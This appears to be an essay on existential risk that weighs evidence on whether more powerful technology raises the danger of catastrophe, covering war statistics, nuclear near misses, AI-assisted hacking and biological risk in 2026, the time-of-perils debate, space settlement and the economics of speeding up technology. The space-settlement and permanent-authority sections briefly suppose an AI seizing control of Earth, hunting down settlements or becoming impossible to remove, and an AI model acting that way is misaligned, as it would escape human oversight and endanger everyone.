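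These results are a reason to trust superforecasters less on AI, but they do not show that the experts were right about extinction. Todd also notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now. Forecasters can therefore misjudge what AI can do and still be right about its effects. If a superforecaster gave extinction a low chance mainly because powerful AI seemed a long way off, that forecast should now rise. If the forecast was low because killing everyone is extremely hard, faster progress in mathematics is a much weaker reason to raise it.

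### Fewer deaths, and a larger worst case

Smaller harms are much better recorded, and many have declined. In the 1920s natural disasters killed about half a million people a year, according to the database EM-DAT. In the 2010s they killed around 50,000 a year, although the world's population had more than tripled. The early average depends heavily on a few famines and floods, but better forecasts, stronger buildings and faster food relief have clearly saved many lives.

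Flying has become much safer even as planes have become larger, faster and far more numerous. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra (2024) calculated in *Airline safety: Still getting better?* that one passenger died for every 350,000 who boarded between 1968 and 1977, and one for every 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022. More powerful technology therefore need not be more dangerous. Investigators study every serious crash, and manufacturers and airlines then change their designs and procedures. This works because each crash kills at most a few hundred people, and everyone else can learn from it.

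Disease has followed a similar course. About four in ten children died before the age of five in 1800, compared with about one in 27 today. The influenza pandemic of 1918 killed perhaps 50 million people, or almost 3% of humanity. COVID-19 killed a far smaller share, even counting estimates of unrecorded deaths, and companies had working vaccines within a year. The virus was also less deadly than the 1918 strain, so medicine explains only part of the difference.

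These trends rule out the simplest version of the power-risk claim, that every increase in power makes life more dangerous. But the claim is about catastrophe, and people can now cause far larger catastrophes than before. Nobody had a nuclear weapon at the start of 1945. By the mid-1980s there were about 70,000 warheads, and roughly 12,000 remain. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in *Nature Food* (2022) that smoke from a nuclear war between the United States and Russia could block enough sunlight to starve more than five billion people. Other scientists expect less smoke to reach the upper atmosphere, and therefore a milder famine, but the explosions alone could kill more people than any earlier war.

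Death rates can fall for decades while the risk of a rare catastrophe grows. Suppose better technology saves 500,000 lives a year but also creates a 0.1% yearly chance of a war that kills a billion people. That risk amounts to an average of a million deaths a year, so the world has become more dangerous overall. Yet there is a 95% chance that no such war happens in the first 50 years, in which case anyone who looked only at deaths during that period would find steady improvement.

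### Has war declined?

In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), Pinker argued that nearly every kind of violence had declined over the centuries. For war, his strongest evidence was that the great powers had not fought one another since the Korean War. Smaller wars had also become less deadly. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), he put battle deaths at about 22 per 100,000 people a year during the Korean War, 5 during the Iran–Iraq War of the 1980s, and less than 0.5 for most of the 2000s.

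Pinker measured deaths as a share of the population, because the same number of deaths means a lower risk for each person when more people are alive. This makes the Second World War look less exceptional, although it probably killed more people than any other war. The measure is useful for estimating a person's chance of dying in a war, but less useful for estimating how destructive a war could be.

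Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb (2016), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, objected that averages mean little for something as uneven as war. They studied about 565 wars from the past two thousand years. Most were small, but a few were so large that they dominated the total death toll. In data like these, the average of past wars usually understates the true average, because the largest possible war has probably not happened yet. They also found that wars with at least ten million deaths came more than a century apart on average, at irregular intervals, so seventy years without one was no evidence of a trend.

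Aaron Clauset (2018) reached a similar conclusion from better data in *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars*. He used the 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003 to build a model in which the rate of wars and the distribution of their sizes never change. The model often produced quiet periods as long as the one after 1945. Clauset calculated that the postwar peace would have to last another 100 to 140 years to be statistically distinguishable from chance.

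It takes a very long peace to show that major wars have become less likely. If wars on the scale of the two world wars happened at random, twice a century on average, there would be about a 20% chance of getting through the 81 years since 1945 without one. Most scientists would want that chance to be below 5% before they ruled out luck.

War may still have declined despite Clauset's result, because the largest wars are too rare for his test to detect a real decline quickly. Pinker can also point to evidence that doesn't depend on counting world wars. Trade and democracy have grown, and states now rarely seize territory by force, all of which might have made war less likely. But this evidence is open to argument, unlike the airline figures, and recent events have weakened it. Russia invaded Ukraine to take territory, and 2022 was the deadliest year for organised violence since the Rwandan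 genocide of 1994, according to the Uppsala Conflict Data Program.

Nuclear weapons make this dispute especially hard to settle. They may have prevented a third world war by making leaders afraid to start one. If so, they made large wars less frequent but the worst possible war far more destructive, and danger could have increased despite seventy or eighty years without a world war.

### Nuclear close calls

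Near misses offer a way to study a disaster that has not happened. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped practice depth charges to force up a Soviet submarine, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts the captain wanted to fire it, and a fellow officer, Vasili Arkhipov, talked him out of it. In November 1979, data from a training exercise caused computers at the American air defence headquarters to show a massive Soviet attack. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged that a real attack would have involved far more, and told his superiors it was a false alarm. The system's satellites had picked up sunlight reflected from clouds.

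*Too Close for Comfort*, a Chatham House report by Patricia Lewis and colleagues (2014), lists 13 cases between 1962 and 2002 in which nuclear weapons were nearly used. The risk these cases imply depends on how close each came to disaster. If each had a 2% chance of leading to nuclear war, the chance of at least one war would have been 1 − 0.98^13, or about 23%. If each had a 10% chance, it would have been about 75%. Nobody can measure these chances, and the same incident can suggest either more danger or less. When the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged a missile warning to be a false alarm in 1983, his case gave evidence that warning systems fail, but also that people check before they act.

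The number of nuclear close calls is also uncertain. Governments keep many incidents secret, particularly recent ones, so the shortage of known cases since 2002 is weak evidence that nuclear weapons have become safer. But witnesses and journalists have reasons to exaggerate how close an incident came to disaster.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues used the Cuban missile crisis to compare human-made risk with natural risk. President Kennedy put the chance that the crisis would end in nuclear war at between one in three and one in two. If the chance was one in three, and one nuclear war in a thousand would kill everyone, the risk of extinction that year was about 1 in 3,000. That is more than four times their highest upper limit on natural extinction risk and more than 250 times their lowest.

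Kennedy's odds are also an opinion, and the share of nuclear wars that would cause extinction is an assumption. Moreover, 1962 was an exceptional year. Averaged over the 81 years since 1945, the risk from the crisis would add about 1 in 243,000 a year, which is higher than the natural limit of 1 in 870,000 but lower than the other limits in the table. The crisis therefore makes it plausible that nuclear weapons are more likely than nature to cause extinction, but the difference is much smaller than in 1962 alone. Nuclear weapons are clearly the greater risk for a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, because nuclear war could do this far more easily than it could kill everyone, and no natural disaster in recorded history except perhaps the Black Death has done it.

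### Hacking in 2026

Computer security is a better place to look for a link between power and danger, because capabilities change within months and attacks happen daily. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software before others gained similar abilities. Anthropic called the model a "watershed moment for security", and independent tests partly supported this claim. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that Mythos could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks, work that would take professionals days. Two years earlier, the best models had struggled with beginner-level tasks.

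A month later, the expected wave of attacks had not arrived. Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) reported that some people in the industry thought the reaction was overblown. It was still early to judge, because Anthropic had kept the model away from most potential attackers.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June and distinguished finding a software flaw from working out how to exploit it. On an index of about fifteen tests, mostly of the ability to exploit flaws, Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of three to thirteen months. This was a real jump, but if the trend had continued, models would have reached the same level by about November.

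The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. In May, 21 large organisations recorded more than three and a half times as many serious flaws as in a typical month of 2025. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free use for the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much funding. In curl, a widely used program that other AI tools had already checked, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

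Defenders found all these flaws and wanted to repair them, so a rise in the number found could make software safer. By the autumn, developers were repairing an unusually large number of flaws. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand in one month. In early November, experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks that exploited such flaws.

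Three weeks later, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attackers combined automated hacking tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. The tools worked faster and searched more thoroughly than people, and they cost little to run. But none of the weaknesses they exploited were new, and standard security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks.

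The two reports are compatible. Attackers can use AI more often without exploiting the newly discovered flaws, and some AI-assisted attacks may have replaced manual ones. The NCSC also noted that the current tools are noisy and easy to detect, so defenders probably notice a larger share of these attacks than of quieter ones. It gave no number for the rise.

Still, the rise fits the power-risk claim fairly well, at least for small harms. It came through cheaper access, as Joy and Sotos would have expected, and not through the most powerful model. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) judged that AI was unlikely to change what attackers want but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency. David Chismon, one of the agency's technology chiefs, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because nobody can yet rely on automated defence. But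 if ordinary precautions would have stopped nearly every attack, defenders can already reduce the danger and have been slow to do so.

AI attacks may be becoming less dependent on familiar weaknesses. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had broken into the institute's hardest test network in every completed run. Unlike the networks in the April tests, this one had strong security and no planted route in. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. The NCSC responded the same day with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), a more urgent title than that of its post a week earlier, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*.

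The test exaggerates the immediate danger in some ways. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and Zorz (2026) notes in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that nobody was defending the network and that a configuration error gave the models an easier start than AISI intended. However, a successful run typically took less than two days and cost less than $500. If cheap open models catch up, as they have with earlier abilities, the NCSC's reassurance that attackers rely on old weaknesses may no longer hold.

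Evidence from hacking supports the claim that more capable tools lead to more frequent attacks, but none of these attacks has come close to an existential catastrophe. Whether frequent attacks could cause one depends on what attackers can reach, such as power grids or weapons, and on whether people can repair the damage.

### AI and biological risk

Biology is closer to the catastrophic end of the scale, but the evidence there is thinner. In October 2026 Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, the British security service, warned that AI could change the threat from biological weapons. According to EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026), AISI had found that models were getting better at answering questions about biology but still struggled to complete a whole design task in the laboratory sciences. Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major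 AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (2026) adds that government AI institutes in Britain and the United States now treat a major AI-assisted attack as a credible concern, meaning one possible enough to prepare for. Neither government has published a probability.

The best direct test of whether AI helps beginners, a laboratory trial in 2025, found no clear benefit. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and found a reason for this result: the models had often given wrong advice. Newer models made fewer mistakes. Many people had taken the result as a sign that anyone who has only read the instructions lacks the practical skill to do harm. Lack of skill may still be a serious obstacle, but the trial cannot show how large it is when the advice is good.

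There are also signs that people are trying to use AI to develop biological weapons. In September Anthropic announced that it had blocked attempts to use its models for research that could have led to such weapons (ABC News, *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI*, 2026). A company cannot know whether an attempt it blocked would have succeeded, or how many people turned to a model with weaker safeguards. Biological attacks have no equivalent of the daily record that made the rise in hacking visible, and a single successful attack could do more harm than all the hacking of 2026.

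## Would the danger pass if humanity survived the transition?

If more powerful technology always brought more danger, humanity's long-term prospects would be poor, because people will probably go on inventing. But several writers who think the present danger is high also think it is temporary. In *Pale Blue Dot* (1994), the astronomer Carl Sagan imagined a sequence of events that might occur on many planets. Life evolves intelligence, learns the laws of nature and soon has the power to destroy itself. Some civilizations then limit what their members may do and survive what he called the "time of perils", while others perish. Sagan thought humans had become "powerful without becoming commensurately wise", and would surely destroy themselves if they kept gaining power without gaining wisdom.

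The moral philosopher Derek Parfit held a similar view. In *On What Matters* (2011), he wrote that people now live in the "hinge of history", and that if they act wisely in the next few centuries, humanity will survive its most dangerous period. He had explained in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) why survival mattered so much to him. A war that killed 99% of humanity would be terrible, he argued, but one that killed everyone would be many times worse, because it would also prevent all the lives that could have followed.

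Ord calls the present period the Precipice and dates its start to the first atomic test in 1945. He expects it to last a few centuries at most, because humanity will either bring the risk under control or succumb to it. If the risk stayed at 20% a century, humanity's chance of surviving fifty centuries would be about 1 in 70,000. A risk that high has to end one way or the other, but this is no reason to expect that it will end well.

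The danger could pass if most of it comes from developing new technologies and not from living with them. Nuclear war is a state risk, meaning a danger that persists as long as a given level of technology does, so every year with nuclear arsenals brings another chance of it. A transition risk comes from developing a new technology. The political scientist Matthew Rendall (2024), in *Extinction risk and longtermism*, gives the example of superintelligent AI, which might kill everyone but may not remain a risk if humanity survives its arrival. However, a civilization that keeps inventing will face one transition after another. For the danger to pass, either the dangerous inventions must run out or people must acquire some lasting protection against them.

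### What depends on the answer

Thorstad, the critic of the intelligence explosion, doubts that the danger will pass. In *High risk, low reward* (2023), he points out that people who think the risk is high usually blame new technologies with unprecedented destructive power. Future technologies will probably be far more powerful, so the same reasoning suggests that the risk will rise further unless people learn to manage it.

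He also shows how much depends on whether they do. He starts with a simple model, which he credits to Ord, in which every century of human existence has the same value v, the risk of extinction is r in every century, and nothing of value follows extinction. The expected value of the future is the value of each century multiplied by the chance that humanity survives it, added up over all centuries:

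v[(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + …] = v(1 − r)/r

If each century is equally valuable and existential risk stays at 20% a century, the expected value of the future is 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51 and so on, which adds up to four centuries' worth of value. If the risk is 0.1% a century, the total is 999 centuries' worth.

Suppose people can cut this century's risk by a tenth, but cannot change the risk in later centuries. In this model, the cut is worth a tenth of a century's value whether the risk is high or low. If the risk is 20%, the cut raises the chance of survival by two percentage points, and survival brings five centuries' worth of value on average, including the present century. Multiplying the two gives a tenth of a century. If the risk is 0.1%, survival brings a thousand centuries' worth on average, but the cut raises the chance of it by only a hundredth of a percentage point, which again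 gives a tenth of a century.

Thorstad then looks for ways that reducing a high risk could still have enormous value. Even if people could cut a 20% risk by a tenth in every future century at once, the gain would be worth only five-ninths of a century. The gain would be larger if each century were worth more than the last. Suppose value grew so that the tenth century was worth a hundred times as much as the first. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth would then be worth 4.5 centuries at a 20% risk, but almost 50,000 at a 0.2% risk. Value might also grow faster than that. Settlers who spread through space in all directions at a steady speed would occupy a volume that grew with the cube of time, and if value grew in the same way, the gain at a 20% risk would be about 60 centuries. But he thinks they would have to start soon, because at that risk humanity probably has only a few centuries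 left.

The best rescue, in his view, is the time of perils. Suppose the risk is r for N centuries and then falls permanently to a lower level s. If people cut this century's risk by a fraction f, the gain is:

fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + fr(1 − r)^(N−1) × v(1 − s)/s

The part before the plus sign is the gain during the perilous centuries, which is never more than fv. The rest is the extra chance of surviving this century, multiplied by the chance of surviving the other perilous centuries and by the value of the safe future. With 20% risk for two centuries and 0.1% afterwards, cutting this century's risk by a tenth gives 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.8 × 999, or about 16 centuries' worth of value. (The text of Thorstad's penultimate draft gives 160, but his table and formula give 16. The larger figure belongs to a later risk of 0.01%.)

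His table shows how quickly the gain shrinks as the perilous period gets longer. The figures are in centuries' worth of value, for a cut of a tenth in a 20% risk:

| Length of the perilous period | Later risk 1% a century | Later risk 0.1% | Later risk 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 1.6 | 16 | 160 |
| 5 centuries | 0.9 | 8.3 | 82 |
| 10 centuries | 0.4 | 2.8 | 26.9 |
| 20 centuries | 0.1 | 0.4 | 3.0 |
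| 50 centuries | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Thorstad compares humanity's situation to that of a person who has a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts only the weekend and a long, happy life will follow, it makes sense to spend a great deal on surviving until Monday. If it lasts all year, the person will almost certainly die whatever they do, and would do better to enjoy the time they have.

His general conclusion that pessimism about the risk weakens the case for reducing it does not hold when the perilous period is short. In the two-century case, cutting a 10% risk by a tenth is worth about 9 centuries, while cutting a 20% risk by a tenth is worth about 16. The formula's term for the safe future is largest when r, the risk per century, equals 1/N, where N is the number of perilous centuries. With a five-century period, for example, pessimism strengthens the case until the risk reaches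 20% a century and weakens it above that.

The models also assume that people know the risk. Rendall objects that some suspected dangers may not exist. Superintelligent AI, for example, might be impossible, and if so, it is impossible in every century. Suppose a danger has a 50% chance of being real and, if real, a 20% chance of killing everyone each century. The risk this century is then 10%. If it stayed at 10%, humanity would have about a 0.5% chance of lasting fifty centuries. The chance is instead about 50%, because there is a 50% chance that the danger never existed. Part of today's estimated risk could therefore disappear without anyone becoming wiser or safer. But this argument does not apply to dangers known to be real, such as nuclear weapons.

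### Growing wiser

Sagan hoped that humanity's wisdom would catch up with its power. Thorstad objects that neither Sagan nor Ord explains in much detail what wisdom would consist of, why it should grow quickly, or how it would reduce the risk enough. In the two-century example, the risk has to fall 200-fold, from 20% to 0.1%. Bostrom has suggested that an optimist could expect prejudice to recede this century and people to get used to thinking about global risks. Thorstad finds this reasonable but thinks such changes are far too modest to reduce the risk that much.

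Ord compares humanity to a young person who has yet to acquire virtues such as patience, prudence and unity. Humanity as a whole could acquire them even if individuals stayed much the same, just as a court can be fairer than any of its judges. Thorstad considers how much unity would help. A country with 5% of the world's people suffers only about a twentieth of the loss in a global catastrophe, so a united humanity would have at most twenty times as much reason to prevent one as that country does. That would still leave the reduction in risk well short of 200-fold.

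But this calculation covers only one benefit of unity. Countries that trusted one another would also have less reason to build the weapons or race for the technologies that cause much of the danger. How much this would reduce the risk depends on how much of it comes from rivalry between states, since terrorism and mistakes would still be possible in a united world.

Thorstad is more convincing about patience. Some governments have appointed commissioners to protect future generations, but he doubts that voters would accept a government much more patient than they are. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) suggests that danger could even make people less patient. In its model, having children can partly or fully make up for the risk of one's own death, but not for the risk of human extinction. A higher risk of extinction therefore makes people care less about the future and gives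 them less incentive to invest in preventing extinction.

History gives a more mixed picture than the model. The year after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline and signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests. Fear made them more careful, at least for a while. But both later built many more warheads, so the episode is much stronger evidence that governments can learn from a near miss than that they learn enough.

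Some economists expect growing wealth to end the danger by making safety affordable. Thorstad replies that they model the risk as a result of consumption, when most of it comes from technology.

### Settling other planets

Sagan thought every civilization that survived would have to settle space, and Ćirković has defended the same idea. A catastrophe on one planet would then leave people alive on others. Settling other planets would protect well against asteroids and volcanoes, which are very unlikely to devastate two planets in quick succession. But Ord attributes almost none of the danger to natural causes, so eliminating natural risks would barely lower his estimate of the total.

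The larger dangers come from people. Thorstad asks why a machine that had taken control of the Earth could not also deal with a few colonists on Mars, or why scientists who could kill everyone on Earth with a disease could not get it to another planet. Settlements around other stars would be safer because even light takes years to travel between stars, so they might have time to prepare. But he expects such settlements to be many millennia in the future, which is too late if the perilous period has to be short.

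Rendall replies in *Space settlement and the time of perils* (2024) that only a few settlements need to survive. A misaligned AI could send a harmful message at the speed of light, but somebody would have to receive it. Some groups would probably leave Earth for religious or moral reasons, or to protect humanity from extinction, and might cut off contact with everyone else. He thinks that with even ten settlements in the solar system, there is a reasonable chance that some would cut themselves off.

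A commenter answered that distances within the solar system are too short to help much, since a present-day spacecraft can reach Pluto in about ten years. The commenter added that settlements elsewhere would be more fragile than the Earth. An AI that wanted every available resource would have a reason to seek out even isolated settlements. Another reader pointed out that settlers would need very advanced technology to survive and might depend on the Earth for supplies. Rendall accepts that space settlement could also create new dangers, including wars between planets.

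The protection from settling space depends mainly on how much risk the settlements share. If ten settlements each had an independent 20% chance of destruction in a century, the chance of losing all ten that century would be about one in ten million. But if a single danger had a 1% chance of destroying them all, the total risk would be at least 1%, however many settlements there were. In Thorstad's table, a later risk of 1% gives a gain of only 1.6 centuries even after the shortest perilous period. Settling space would therefore have to protect people even from the dangers they carry with them. Rendall's hermit settlements might do this, but nobody has shown that they are likely.

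### An authority that manages the risk

In a footnote, Thorstad acknowledges that AI might end the time of perils, for example by putting civilization under the control of a single entity able to manage existential risks. He sets this possibility aside, saying it raises too many questions about AI to settle within the paper. Many of his opponents, however, consider AI the most important way the time of perils could end.

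Advanced AI is also the only one of these ways out of the danger that could easily arrive soon enough. Institutions mature slowly and interstellar travel may take millennia, but many forecasters expect AI to surpass people within decades. If building it were the last great danger, the perilous period might last only one century. Suppose the risk of extinction were 20% in that century and 0.1% in each century afterwards. Cutting the 20% risk by a tenth, to 18%, would then add about 20 centuries to humanity's expected survival.

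Carl Shulman, who studies existential risk, gives the most specific account of how technology could bring lasting safety. The EA Forum's *Time of perils* quotes his argument that this risk will quite likely approach zero within a few centuries if civilization survives. In his account, cheap detectors, barriers and sterilization would protect people from engineered diseases. Small-scale local production would let people rebuild industry after a disaster, and advanced technology would let neutral countries survive a nuclear winter. AI systems that share human goals would block those that do not, and could enforce treaties against weapons of mass destruction for billions of years.

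This case is stronger than the appeal to wisdom because it includes a protection against each danger, even the engineered diseases that space settlement does little to stop. But most of the protections work only if defence stays ahead of attack as both improve. A defence against today's diseases might fail against the next century's. Shulman's argument for permanent safety therefore depends mainly on AI that can foresee or prevent later dangers.

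Rendall thinks a benign superintelligence with a permanent advantage over its competitors might neutralise the other risks. He agrees with Thorstad that the protection would have to cover every serious risk and never lapse. If the risk were 0.1% in most centuries but returned to 20% in one out of every fifty, humanity could expect about 200 more centuries instead of the 999 it could expect without lapses.

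A permanent authority would have the same problem as Bostrom's surveillance state, because nobody could remove it if its values were bad. Building it would also mean developing, and perhaps racing towards, the technology that Ord considers the greatest single danger. This way out is plausible, but people can use it only if they first solve the hardest problem and choose the right goals before they lose the ability to change them.

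### Is a small chance enough?

Thorstad has softened his view of the time of perils hypothesis. He called it "probably false" in the abstract of an earlier version of his paper, *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), but in the later version he finds the arguments for it inconclusive. In *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out*, the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell (2025) replies that inconclusive arguments are enough for Thorstad's opponents, because even a 1% chance that humanity can reach lasting safety gives the future an enormous expected value. To rule this out, Thorstad would have to show that lasting safety is vanishingly unlikely.

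In Thorstad's model, even a 1% chance of a safer future can account for most of the value of reducing risk now, and the amount it adds depends on how safe that future would be. Suppose the risk has a 99% chance of staying at 20% per century forever and a 1% chance of falling after two centuries. If it would fall to 0.1%, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth about 0.26 centuries, compared with 0.1 if there were no chance of it falling. If it would fall to one in a hundred million, the same cut is worth about 16,000 centuries.

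In *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025), Thorstad answers that such scenarios combine several strong claims. The risk must be very high now, fall by a factor of ten thousand or more within a few centuries, and then stay low without exception for perhaps a million or a billion years. He does not think it obvious that this combination deserves a probability anywhere near 1%. Anyone can invent a scenario with enormous stakes, such as a future dictator who tortures everyone for a very long time, so people have to ask how plausible a scenario is before they base decisions on its stakes.

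Chappell responds in the comments that his argument already makes an exception for cases where opposite possibilities cancel out. He also objects that Thorstad treats his own starting assumptions as the default and expects everyone else to refute them. Chappell thinks being nearly certain that lasting safety is impossible is the far more extreme position, given how little anyone knows about technology even a few centuries from now.

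Rendall is right that Thorstad's four claims should not be multiplied as if they were independent, because anything powerful enough to cut the risk ten-thousand-fold, such as a permanent world authority, would probably also keep it low. Rendall gives a 5–10% chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival, but when a reader asked why he had not chosen 0.5% or 50%, he said it was just his subjective judgement. Thorstad's demand for better evidence is fair here, because nobody has a record of civilizations from which to estimate the odds.

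The risk does not have to fall suddenly either. A commenter on Chappell's essay worked out that if the risk in the Nth century is proportional to 1/N, the expected value of the future is infinite. Laplace's rule gives this pattern, since each century of survival is evidence that the risk is lower than people feared. But the total grows very slowly. If the risk is a half in the first century, a third in the second, a quarter in the third and so on, the next million centuries are together worth only about 13 centuries of certain survival. The expected value can therefore be infinite even if the future will almost certainly be short.

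The pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, accepts that doubts about lasting safety might make reducing the risk a hundred times less valuable, but argues that the possible future is so large that this hardly matters. A commenter replied that the argument began with the claim that dangerous technology could prevent a vast future, but now also depends on the claim that some technology, used well, could remove the danger from all the others. People who do not believe in superintelligence have little reason to accept that second claim.

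Chappell and Bentham's Bulldog argue that reducing the risk is important, which is different from predicting that the danger will pass. Someone who acts on a 1% chance of lasting safety because the stakes are high still expects the danger to continue or end in disaster.

### What the silent sky can tell us

Sagan's story takes place on many planets, so the fate of other civilizations would be the best evidence of how it usually ends. Astronomers have found no other civilizations. In his 1998 essay *The Great Filter*, Hanson argued that this silence could be a warning. Our galaxy has more than a hundred billion stars, many of them billions of years older than the sun. A civilization that spread at even a small fraction of the speed of light could cross the galaxy in a few million years, and would probably change the places it settled in ways we could see.

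Since no civilization seems to have spread through the galaxy, at least one step between lifeless matter and such a civilization must be extremely unlikely. Hanson called this obstacle the Great Filter. It may lie behind us, perhaps in the origin of life, the evolution of complex cells or the development of intelligence, in which case humanity has already been lucky. But if all those steps are easy, the filter lies ahead, and civilizations like ours nearly always fail to spread, possibly because they destroy themselves. By this reasoning, finding life on Mars that started independently would be bad news, because it would suggest that one of the early steps is easy.

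Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Ord replied in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018) that the silence is much less surprising than it seems. People usually estimate the number of civilizations by multiplying best guesses for each step, which hides how uncertain the guesses are. Suppose a star has to pass nine steps to produce a civilization, and the best guess for each is a one-in-ten chance. A hundred billion stars would then produce about a hundred civilizations, and an empty galaxy would be almost impossible. But if each chance is equally likely to be anything from zero to 20%, the galaxy is empty in about a fifth of cases, even though the average is still a hundred civilizations. This is because a few very low chances can make even one civilization unlikely among a hundred billion stars.

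Estimates of how often life begins differ by many factors of ten. When Sandberg and his colleagues used ranges that reflected this uncertainty, they found a substantial chance that humanity is alone, even before they considered that we have detected no other civilizations. The lack of detections should therefore come as little surprise, whether or not civilizations tend to destroy themselves. After including it as evidence, they put the chance that humanity is alone at 53–99.6% for the galaxy and 39–85% for the observable universe.

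The silence can still be evidence of self-destruction, but how strong that evidence is depends on what people believe about the earlier steps. Someone might start with a 10% credence that technological civilizations nearly always destroy themselves before they spread. If they were certain that such civilizations arise often, the silence would raise this credence to almost 100%. If they thought there was a 50% chance that the early steps are so hard that nobody else exists, it would rise only to about 18%, and with a 90% chance, only to 11%. As long as nobody knows how life began, the silence is a weak reason to expect disaster.

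The absence of visible alien activity is even weaker evidence about AI. A nuclear war or an engineered disease would leave a silent planet, but an AI that destroyed its makers might go on to spread through space. If that happened often, astronomers would have nearly as much reason to expect visible activity as if the makers had survived.

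## Would slowing technology make catastrophe less likely?

Slowing technology may make catastrophe less likely if new technology brings most of the danger, but it also keeps a society longer at whatever level of danger it has already reached. In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), economist Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs an investment firm, built a formal argument on this point. They concluded that people who care about humanity's long-term survival should usually want technology to advance faster.

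### Less time in danger

Their argument begins with the chance that an existential catastrophe never happens. With a constant hazard rate μ, the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt). If the rate changes over time, μt becomes the sum of all the yearly rates. Over the whole future, this sum is the cumulative risk, X, and the chance that humanity never destroys itself is:

e^(−X)

Humanity's chance of surviving indefinitely depends on X, the hazard rate (the yearly risk of existential catastrophe) added up over all future years. If X is 0.5, the chance is 61%. If X is 2, it is 14%, and if X is infinite, it is zero. Suppose the hazard rate starts at 1% a year and halves every century. The first century adds 1 to X, the next adds 0.5, the one after that 0.25, and the total never exceeds 2. But if the rate settles at any level above zero, X grows without limit. Humanity can therefore last only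 if the hazard rate falls towards zero fast enough to keep X finite.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner then add up the risk by level of technology instead of by year. Let A be the level of technology, δ(A) the hazard rate at that level, and dA/dt the speed at which technology advances. A small advance dA takes a time of dA divided by that speed, so:

X = ∫ δ(A) / (dA/dt) dA, from today's level to infinity

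Speed appears only in the denominator, so if technology advances twice as fast, society spends half as long at each level and runs half the risk there. This holds for state risk, which depends on how advanced technology is, not on how quickly it got there.

Suppose a stage of technology carries a hazard rate of 1% a year and lasts 50 years. The table shows what happens if people get through it in half the time, and if their haste also makes each year more dangerous.

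| Years in the stage | Yearly hazard | Risk added to X | Chance of surviving the stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1% | 0.5 | 61% |
| 25 | 1% | 0.25 | 78% |
| 25 | 2% | 0.5 | 61% |
| 25 | 3% | 0.75 | 47% |

Crossing the dangerous stage in 25 years instead of 50 raises the chance of survival from 61% to 78% if the yearly hazard stays the same. If going faster doubles the yearly hazard, the chance stays at 61%, and if it more than doubles the hazard, the chance falls below 61%.

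People living through a faster transition could easily misjudge it. Suppose a second stage follows, with a hazard of 2% a year for another 50 years, and then lasting safety. The chance of surviving both stages is 22% at the normal pace and 47% at double the pace. Yet in year 30 the faster society faces a 2% hazard while the slower one still faces 1%, so anyone who compared the two that year would think speed had made things worse.

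Permanent stagnation is the worst policy in this model. A society that stops advancing at a hazard rate of 1% a year has a 37% chance of surviving a century and about a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving a thousand years. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to 1924. The hazard rate may have been much lower then, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs and the rest of the century again. If such shocks kept recurring, a catastrophe would presumably happen eventually.

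Unlike stagnation, a pause adds only a limited amount of risk. Ten more years at a 1% annual risk of catastrophe multiply the chance of survival by about 0.9, so a ten-year pause is worthwhile if it improves safety in the later stages enough to outweigh that reduction.

The model is also of little use if advanced technology never becomes safe. X is then infinite, and a temporary change of speed affects when catastrophe happens but not whether it does. At a hazard of 0.01% a year, humanity would last 10,000 years on average, compared with 100 years at 1%. Anyone who values the extra time has a reason to stop at the safer level, even though humanity would not survive for ever at either.

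### When haste adds to the danger

Transition risk comes from developing a technology, so spending less time at each level does not reduce it. The economist Charles Jones modelled this kind of risk in *Life and Growth* (2016) as Russian roulette, in which every new idea carries a small chance of killing everyone. As with Bostrom's urn, the total risk depends on how many inventions people make, not how quickly they make them. Slowing down therefore only postpones the danger, and people can avoid it only by leaving some inventions unmade.

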